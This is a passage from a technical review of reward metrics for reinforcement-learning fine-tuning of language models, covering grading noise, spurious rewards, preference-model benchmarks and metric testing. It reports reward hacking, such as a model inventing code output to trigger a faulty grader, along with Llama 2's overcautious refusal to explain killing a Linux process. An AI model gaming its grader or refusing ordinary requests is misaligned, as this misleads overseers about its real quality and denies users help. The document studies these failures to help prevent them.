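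Variance also depends on the policy, so the best metric for training one model may be a poor one for training another. Suppose one metric gives a high score only to summaries that mention the bicycle ride, and another only to summaries that mention the man's nerves. A policy that often mentions the ride and never the nerves can learn from the first metric, but all its answers score the same on the second. For a policy with the opposite habits, the reverse is true. Razin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur even when the starting policies have equal average quality.

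To test the theory, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and used an existing preference model as the gold score. They then trained five preference models on pairs labelled by that gold score, varying how many of the pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth metric was the gold score with its differences compressed and its ranking unchanged. The table shows three of the five trained models and the two perfectly accurate metrics, all normalised to a common scale:

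| Metric | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold score, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold score | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

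Training on the compressed gold score raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate metrics did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect preference models worked better than the gold score itself. With longer training, quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect models and could decline.

After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These correlations are based on only a handful of metrics, and the researchers designed one of them to have perfect accuracy but low reward variance, which partly explains the negative correlation for accuracy.

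Another experiment used four public preference models to train several Pythia and Llama models, and the preference model that worked best differed from one language model to another. The experiment also showed that high variance alone doesn't make a preference model the best choice. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on a standard benchmark, produced the highest variance for every language model and the largest rise in the score it assigned, but its errors kept it from producing the largest rise in gold score.

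The theory simplifies real training. All the theorems assume exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and those that compare preference models also assume that each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter. The experiments suggest that the conclusions hold without these assumptions, but they covered only policies of up to 3 billion parameters and used a model as the gold standard.

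Training was also slow partly because the score differences were small. The main experiments used RLOO, which preserves the size of those differences, so the updates were small too. GRPO rescales each group's advantages, so scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 would produce almost the same update as 0, 0.5 and 1. A uniformly compressed metric should therefore do less harm under GRPO. But GRPO can't separate identical scores, and when the true differences are tiny, it magnifies the metric's small errors too.

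### Random grading errors

A metric may separate answers clearly and still rank some of them wrongly. Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, while model judges tend to accept incorrect ones, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). Gupta and Joshi give the paper's figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while the model judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of incorrect ones.

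As with faulty tests, random errors of this kind shrink the reward gap between right and wrong answers to J = 1 − a − b, where a is the rate of false rejections and b is the rate of false acceptances. J is about 0.90 for that rule checker and 0.50 for the judge. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models grading noise with these two rates. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of its analysis, the policy learns more slowly as J falls towards zero, drifts aimlessly at zero and gets worse when J is negative.

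Graders with the same J can still produce different amounts of noise. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem and 10 are right. A grader that only errs by rejecting a fifth of the right answers gives eight rewards, all for right answers. A grader that only errs by accepting a fifth of the wrong answers gives 28 rewards, 18 of them for wrong answers. J is 0.8 in both cases. This may be why false acceptances did more damage than false rejections in the *Rate or Fate?* experiments. At J = 0.3, the final score on programming problems was 16.0 when false rejections predominated, 14.6 when false acceptances did, and 20.8 with clean rewards.

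Plesner and colleagues tested how errors are distributed among the answers. They trained Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reversed some of the test results used as rewards. When they reversed all results for a prompt's whole group of answers, the advantages changed sign. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is

(1 − f)A − fA = (1 − 2f)A

and it still points the right way as long as f is below one half. The average score on 90 validation problems stayed within 1 point of the clean result of 89.0 (out of 100) at error rates of up to 20 per cent, and within about 2 points at 30 per cent. It dropped substantially at 40 per cent. These are averages over a few runs, and at 20 per cent the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

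Grading errors did more harm when they affected individual answers than when they affected whole groups. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the best score was 86.4 with individual errors and 89.1 with group errors, compared with 90.0 without noise. A likely reason is that individual errors cause updates on prompts the model has already mastered. If all eight answers are right and the grader reverses the whole group, the scores are still equal and nothing changes. If it fails just one of them, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.6 and each of the others 0.4. With independent errors of 10 per cent, 57 per cent of perfect groups would contain at least one mistake. The resulting updates cancel on average, but each one changes the weights.

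Other studies found less tolerance for noise. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. In another study, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. That study used a fixed training budget, so models that learned more slowly had no time to catch up, and its settings may also have caused part of the loss.

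### Errors that depend on the answer

A policy can't learn to cause a random error, but it can learn to produce text that reliably misleads the grader. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into the grading of sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they could compute the true answers, they could track real accuracy throughout training.

In two experiments, the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word. With clean grading, accuracy reached 85.6 per cent. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, and when it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. The model could begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly, but to use the word "python", it learned to write code it could not run and then made up the output.

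Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities measured before training. The first is how often the policy already produces the rewarded text, and the second is the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers with this text would have under correct grading. Text that is common and usually goes with wrong answers leads to collapse, while text that goes with right answers leads to a plateau. If the text is rare and goes with wrong answers, the correct rewards usually make it rarer still, so the grader's error has little effect. This is the same covariance argument, applied to the text and the true reward.

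The grader's overall error rate was a poor guide to the training outcome. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the true one, nearly every answer earned the reward after about 50 steps, and learning stalled because the scores no longer differed. The researchers then halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors on only one side of the true value. This reduced grading errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

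Systematic false rejections were less harmful. When the grader rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The policy can recover like this only if it can find a way to avoid the error. If a grader rejected every answer to a category of problems, the policy would have nothing to learn from on those problems.

Using a correct grader on one step in ten largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Permanently improving a grader can add less training time. Gupta and Joshi report that adding a small model to recheck answers rejected by a rule checker gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6 per cent to the time per training step. A more elaborate combination of rules and a model gained 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7 per cent.

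### Gains from meaningless rewards

The claim that metrics need to separate good answers from bad ones faces a serious objection. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose sharply from 49.4 per cent:

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
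| Answer matches an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Answer appears in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct grading. The same rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse, so developers can't rely on random rewards in place of an accurate metric.

Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write code explains much of the gain. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28.0 per cent without. Training with the coin toss eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6 per cent. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59 per cent, accounting for nearly half the gain. Starting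 the model's answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

Shao and colleagues also rewarded every answer that contained the word "python", much as Egashira and colleagues did. This improved the Qwen2.5-Math models instead of ruining them, because code tended to accompany correct answers from these models. A poorly chosen reward can therefore improve a model if it happens to favour a habit that helps on the test.

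A random reward can strengthen a model's habits even though it has no covariance with any feature of the answers. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far a token's probability can move while the software reuses one batch of answers. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.9 gets no further downward push once it falls below 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore removes some of the downward pushes on common tokens and none of the upward ones, so random updates gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Runs without clipping didn't reproduce the steady improvement, and their results went up or down by chance. A constant reward taught the model nothing, as expected when the reward has zero variance.

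Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model was recalling the test. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent, compared with 3.8 and 2.4 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On problems published after the model, Qwen reproduced none and answered only 2 per cent correctly. They also found that the standard chat format lowered the model's initial score, so much of the apparent improvement only restored the score it got without the format.

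They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random ones gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. This is strong evidence that meaningless rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory explains the whole gain on MATH-500, because long calculations differ from competition problems and a habit that helps with one may be useless for the other. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, are consistent with either explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

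Researchers still dispute the mechanism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network that switch the model from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Gupta and Joshi add that the paper's experiments found gains in models outside the Qwen family and a clipping effect too small to provide a learning signal. The paper argues that its training data doesn't overlap with Qwen's, but this doesn't show whether Qwen had seen the test problems.

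Whichever account is right, a higher benchmark score after training doesn't show that the reward was good. If an experimental metric raised Qwen2.5-Math's score by 20 points, it would have done no better than random rewards. Shao and colleagues warn that such gains need not reflect better ability, and advise researchers to test their methods on several families of models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. A run with random rewards, like the one in the BLEU experiments, is another useful control.

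Such controls also matter for research on grading noise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of these, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9 per cent. Wu and colleagues found that this model, too, could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory.

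## Testing a metric before training on it

Developers usually test a metric by comparing its scores with human judgements of a fixed set of outputs. These tests cost far less than a training run, and they expose very bad metrics. The tests are less reliable for predicting which of several decent metrics will produce the best model.

### Reliability and validity

A metric is reliable if it gives the same output the same score every time, and valid if the score tracks the quality the developer wants to measure. By this definition, a word counter is perfectly reliable, and so is a preference model with fixed weights, but neither is necessarily a valid measure of quality. A language model acting as judge is often less reliable, since its verdict can change when the developer resamples it or swaps the order of two answers.

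Poor reliability, meaning that repeated scorings of the same outputs disagree, limits a metric's validity, or how well its scores track true quality. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable part and a random error that changes with every scoring and correlates with nothing else. The correlation R between two separate scorings of the same outputs is then the share of the variance that comes from the stable part, and the score's correlation with true quality can't exceed √R. If R is 0.64, the limit is 0.8. Averaging four scorings of each output raises R to 0.88 and the limit to 0.94. Averaging doesn't remove stable errors, such as a bias toward long answers.

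### Agreement with people

Researchers usually test a preference model's validity by measuring pairwise accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs in which the model scores the preferred output higher. They also report correlations between scores and human ratings, but these can mislead if they pool answers to different prompts. A metric that only gives higher scores to answers to easy questions, which people also tend to rate higher, will correlate with human ratings even if it doesn't score good answers above bad ones to the same question. Training on it would achieve nothing, because training compares answers to the same prompt.

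As with InstructGPT's labellers, disagreement among people limits how accurate any metric can be. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing a metric's agreement with people against people's agreement among themselves. In chemistry, a domain new to the translation metrics, the metrics scored 0.78 to 0.83 on the study's measure of agreement, while people scored 0.96. The comparison reveals a large gap that a score of about 0.8 would not show on its own.

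Accuracy also depends on which answers the test compares. Suppose the quality of answers to a prompt has standard deviation s_Q, the metric adds independent noise with standard deviation s_Z, and both follow normal distributions. The metric ranks a random pair correctly with probability

accuracy = ½ + arctan(s_Q/s_Z)/π

If quality and noise have the same standard deviation, accuracy is 75 per cent. If training then removes most of the bad answers, so that quality varies only a third as much while the noise stays the same, accuracy drops to 60 per cent. This may be part of the reason ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to chance once the summaries were good.

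A test set with many easy pairs overstates how accurate a metric will be later in training. Suppose a metric is right on 95 per cent of pairs that include an obviously bad answer, but on only 55 per cent of pairs of good answers. If four-fifths of the test pairs include an obviously bad answer, its overall accuracy is 87 per cent. As training makes bad answers rare, the metric's accuracy on the model's answers falls towards 55 per cent.

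### What accuracy predicts

If noise were a metric's only fault, its accuracy would determine how much of any rise in score was real. That share is s_Q²/(s_Q² + s_Z²), as in the earlier discussion of regressional Goodhart, and combining it with the formula for accuracy gives

real share = sin²[π × (accuracy − ½)]

with the angle in radians:

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the rise in score that is real |
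|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) derived an equivalent relation and tested whether preference models follow it. They trained ten preference models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold standard, with the others as proxies. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold score from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model directly.

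More accurate proxies tended to give better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. With PPO, the most accurate proxy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, about the same as if it had always produced the second-best policy.

Over-optimisation varied even more. Wen and colleagues plotted gold scores under best-of-n selection for proxies with accuracies of roughly 70 to 80 per cent. The scores hardly declined under one gold model, but under another, which they had trained with 15 per cent of its labels reversed, they eventually fell for nearly every proxy. Random errors alone can't produce such a decline, so some of the errors must have been systematic, and pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

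The ten models differed mainly in the amount of label noise, but commercial preference models also differ in their raters, instructions and starting networks. Accuracy may therefore be a poorer guide in practice than in this experiment. The comparison also involved no people, so it doesn't show how well accuracy predicts human approval of the trained model.

Changing the test set helped only a little. With five responses per prompt instead of two, the correlation for best-of-n selection rose from 0.64 to between 0.65 and 0.68 on most measures, and the results for PPO were similar. The most predictive pairs compared an average response with a poor one for best-of-n selection, but a good response with an average one for PPO. This supports testing a metric on good responses if it will be used for reinforcement learning.

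In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) had already called the wider problem "objective mismatch". Developers train a preference model to predict choices, train a policy to raise that model's score, and then evaluate the policy by other means. Success at one stage may not carry over to the next, but developers commonly assume that the model is improving as long as its reward is rising. Lambert and Calandra cite Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently confusing it with a living creature. Their paper presents an argument without experiments, and it doesn't show which stage caused the refusal. They add that DPO combines the first two stages but doesn't remove the mismatch with evaluation.

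### Benchmarks for preference models

A developer choosing among existing preference models can consult a public benchmark such as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". In five of the areas, the preference model must score the one correct answer higher than each of three wrong ones. Random scoring would succeed 25 per cent of the time. A model with an independent 80 per cent chance of winning each of the three comparisons would succeed only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). On average, models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, which used pairs of answers.

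The sixth area covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A preference model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the differences among the right ones. If "red" scored 0.5 points above "green" for no good reason, the optimal policy in training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of "red" against "green" by about 150.

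Malik and colleagues then compared the benchmark scores of 113 preference models with their results in use. Each preference model picked the best of 16 answers from the same fine-tuned Tülu 3 model on seven standard tests. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87, which is strong evidence that the benchmark can guide best-of-n selection.

The benchmark was much less useful for choosing a reward for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with 17 of the preference models. The weakest gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some top-scoring preference models often failed to improve the policy at all. These had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu but went through different post-training. Results also dropped when the preference model was trained on different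 prompts from those used in PPO.

The trouble probably began as PPO moved the policy away from its starting point. It can't be just that these preference models misjudged Tülu's answers, because the best-of-n test used answers from the same Tülu model and still produced a high correlation. Razin and colleagues' finding that the best preference model varies with the policy may also be relevant. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring preference model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished preference model.

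*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top preference models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. This can happen when developers tune models to a popular benchmark, or when the leading models are so close that other differences matter more. According to Gehrmann, the same work found that pessimistic summaries of a preference model's performance predicted training results better than its average did. A policy can exploit one weak area even if the metric is excellent elsewhere.

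### Lessons from translation metrics

Gehrmann argues that evaluation metrics and preference models do the same job. He bases this partly on two tests in which he tried scorers from one field on the other's benchmarks. In the first, the small translation metric CometKiwi beat GPT-4o on hard translations from English into Chinese and from English into German (68 to 61 per cent for German). It lost to GPT-4o on translations into English from both languages (59 to 77 per cent from Chinese). The researchers who built the benchmark had concluded that hard translations called for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tested any existing translation metric.

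The second test used SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann asked language models whether each of 7,793 summaries was attributable to its article, meaning the article supported it. A dedicated metric trained on similar judgements correlated better with the human answers than any of the prompted models. The prompted models matched the human answer 70 to 74 per cent of the time, about as often as human raters agreed with each other (73 per cent). The dedicated metric's higher correlation may therefore come partly from learning the raters' habits. Two of the strongest language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other in 89 per cent of cases, so they probably share errors, which makes one a poor check on the other.

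Some researchers have begun to combine the fields. *Remedy* (2025), for example, trains a translation metric on human preferences using reward-modelling methods.

Translation researchers also have long experience of testing metrics, through an annual contest at the Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 automatic scorers with human ratings. They report how well each scorer ranked whole translation systems, and how well it ranked translations of the same passage. These are averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations:

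| Scorer | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| o3, with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| o3, without a reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| chrF, which counts shared runs of characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22, trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi, similar but without a reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
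| Sentinel that sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The first column is a form of pairwise accuracy that also accounts for how certain each ranking is. The second is the share of pairs for which the scorer gives the same result as the human rater, whether that is a tie or a preference for one translation. The sentinel that sees only the source text has to give every translation of a passage the same score, so it rates every pair as a tie. Its 0.193 is therefore roughly the share of pairs that people tied. A scorer that picked a winner at random for every pair would get about 0.40.

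GPT-4.1 was the best metric for ranking systems but did only modestly better than random guessing on single passages, the comparison that matters for training. chrF came close to the top on single passages, even though it works much like BLEU. Some of its advantage comes from having a reference, since a reference also raised o3's score by 0.05. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well such metrics did and called for further analysis. The source texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and covered a wider range of languages.

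The sentinels test validity by scoring without information that a good metric should need. CometKiwi uses both the source and the translation, yet it did slightly worse than the sentinel given only the translation. A scorer without the source can't check whether a translation is faithful, so CometKiwi's scores on this material may reflect fluency more than accuracy. Lavie and colleagues also report that purpose-built test cases showed that current scorers tend to overrate fluent but irrelevant text.

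WMT has encountered systems tuned to the metrics that grade them. Some systems generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that a ranking based on automatic metrics may favour such systems, and say that the later human ranking will replace it. Lavie and colleagues analysed systems that "hill-climb" metrics by comparing results for all systems with those for a selected group. COMET-22's score for ranking systems rose from 0.709 on the full set to 0.770 on the selected group, while the scores for BLEU and chrF barely changed. This pattern would be expected if some systems in the full set had been tuned to COMET or similar metrics.

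Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system in the 2026 contest, with no preselection by automatic metrics. The separate contest for automatic metrics continues, with a new focus that WMT (2026) describes as judging translations in context.

Tuning to a metric can still bring real improvement. *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* includes Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of DPO that uses a translation metric in place of human preferences. Human evaluation confirmed the gains, and translation improved even in languages left out of the training.

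### Testing a metric for medical answers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to answer patients' questions and has a preference model that might serve as the reward. The numbers in the following procedure are invented.

The developer first writes down what a good answer is. For a medical question, the answer might have to be medically correct, tell the patient when to seek urgent care, and be easy to follow, with dangerous errors outweighing everything else. Two physicians then rate the same answers independently, and their level of agreement roughly indicates the highest accuracy to expect from the metric. If they often disagree, the definition probably needs work. This step is based mainly on practice, although Stiennon and colleagues' success with closely supervised labellers supports it. The choice of raters also matters. *Remedy* notes that crowdsourced ratings may miss distinctions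 between high-quality translations that professionals' detailed error annotations capture, and the same may be true of medical answers.

The developer next tests the metric on hard pairs. Several answers to each question are drawn from the model to be trained, and physicians choose between answers that both look plausible. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 75 per cent, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so small differences between metrics mean little. The developer should also report accuracy separately for each kind of question. If the metric is right on 90 per cent of general questions but only 55 per cent of questions about doses, and 15 per cent of the pairs concern doses, its overall accuracy is still about 85 per cent. WMT (2025) gives the same reason for its specialised test suites, warning that serious flaws can get "hidden in the average".

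The evidence for choosing pairs this way is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that in some areas, such as code and mathematics, accuracy on one type of prompt best predicted best-of-n results on that same type, but they found no such pattern with PPO. Drawing the test answers from the model being optimised didn't consistently improve predictions either. Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between the preference model and the policy ruined some PPO runs, which suggests checking that the two suit each other.

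The developer can then make small edits with known effects. Multiplying a dose by ten or deleting "not" from a warning should sharply lower the score, while a faithful paraphrase should barely change it. Stiennon and colleagues showed that such edits can reveal what a metric responds to. As with the sentinels, the developer can also score each answer without its question. If the metric predicts the physicians' choices just as well this way, it probably isn't checking whether the answer fits the patient. Developers still have to rely largely on practical judgement to decide whether a metric that passes these tests will train a better model.

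Length and flattery deserve their own tests because strong evidence shows that human choices and preference models can favour both. The developer adds three sentences of true but useless advice to each answer and, in a separate version, praise for the patient's question. If the padding raises the average score by 0.2 and β is 0.05, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a padded answer by about 55. Each question in another set should contain a mistaken belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds, and have one answer that corrects it and one that agrees with it. Gehrmann's survey adds a confident tone and polished style to the list of things to check, along with the order of the answers when a judge compares two.

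A trial of best-of-n selection comes closest to training. The developer picks the highest-scoring answer from 4, 16 and 64 draws, and physicians compare each with a random answer without knowing which is which. If the score keeps rising from 16 to 64 draws but the physicians like the selected answers less, the developer has found over-optimisation before starting a training run. Good evidence supports this trial as a test of selection, but passing it doesn't guarantee success in reinforcement learning. Picking the best of 64 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats from the original model, and a long training run can move the model much further.

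The reward variance across the same draws for each question shows whether the policy would have anything to learn. Theory and small experiments support this check, but the variance should reflect differences that the physicians also see.

Finally, the developer keeps a second metric out of training and uses it to monitor the run. It should come from a different starting model and different raters, because metrics with a common origin tend to share errors. The experience at WMT and the divergence between training judges and independent judges in rubric-based training are good evidence for keeping the training and monitoring metrics separate. For a rubric-based reward, the developer can also use the diagnostic based on the policy's own probabilities, which adds little work. Each time the developer uses the second metric to choose a checkpoint or a setting, the choice favours models that this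 metric overrates, so the physicians should judge the final model on questions that weren't used in those decisions.
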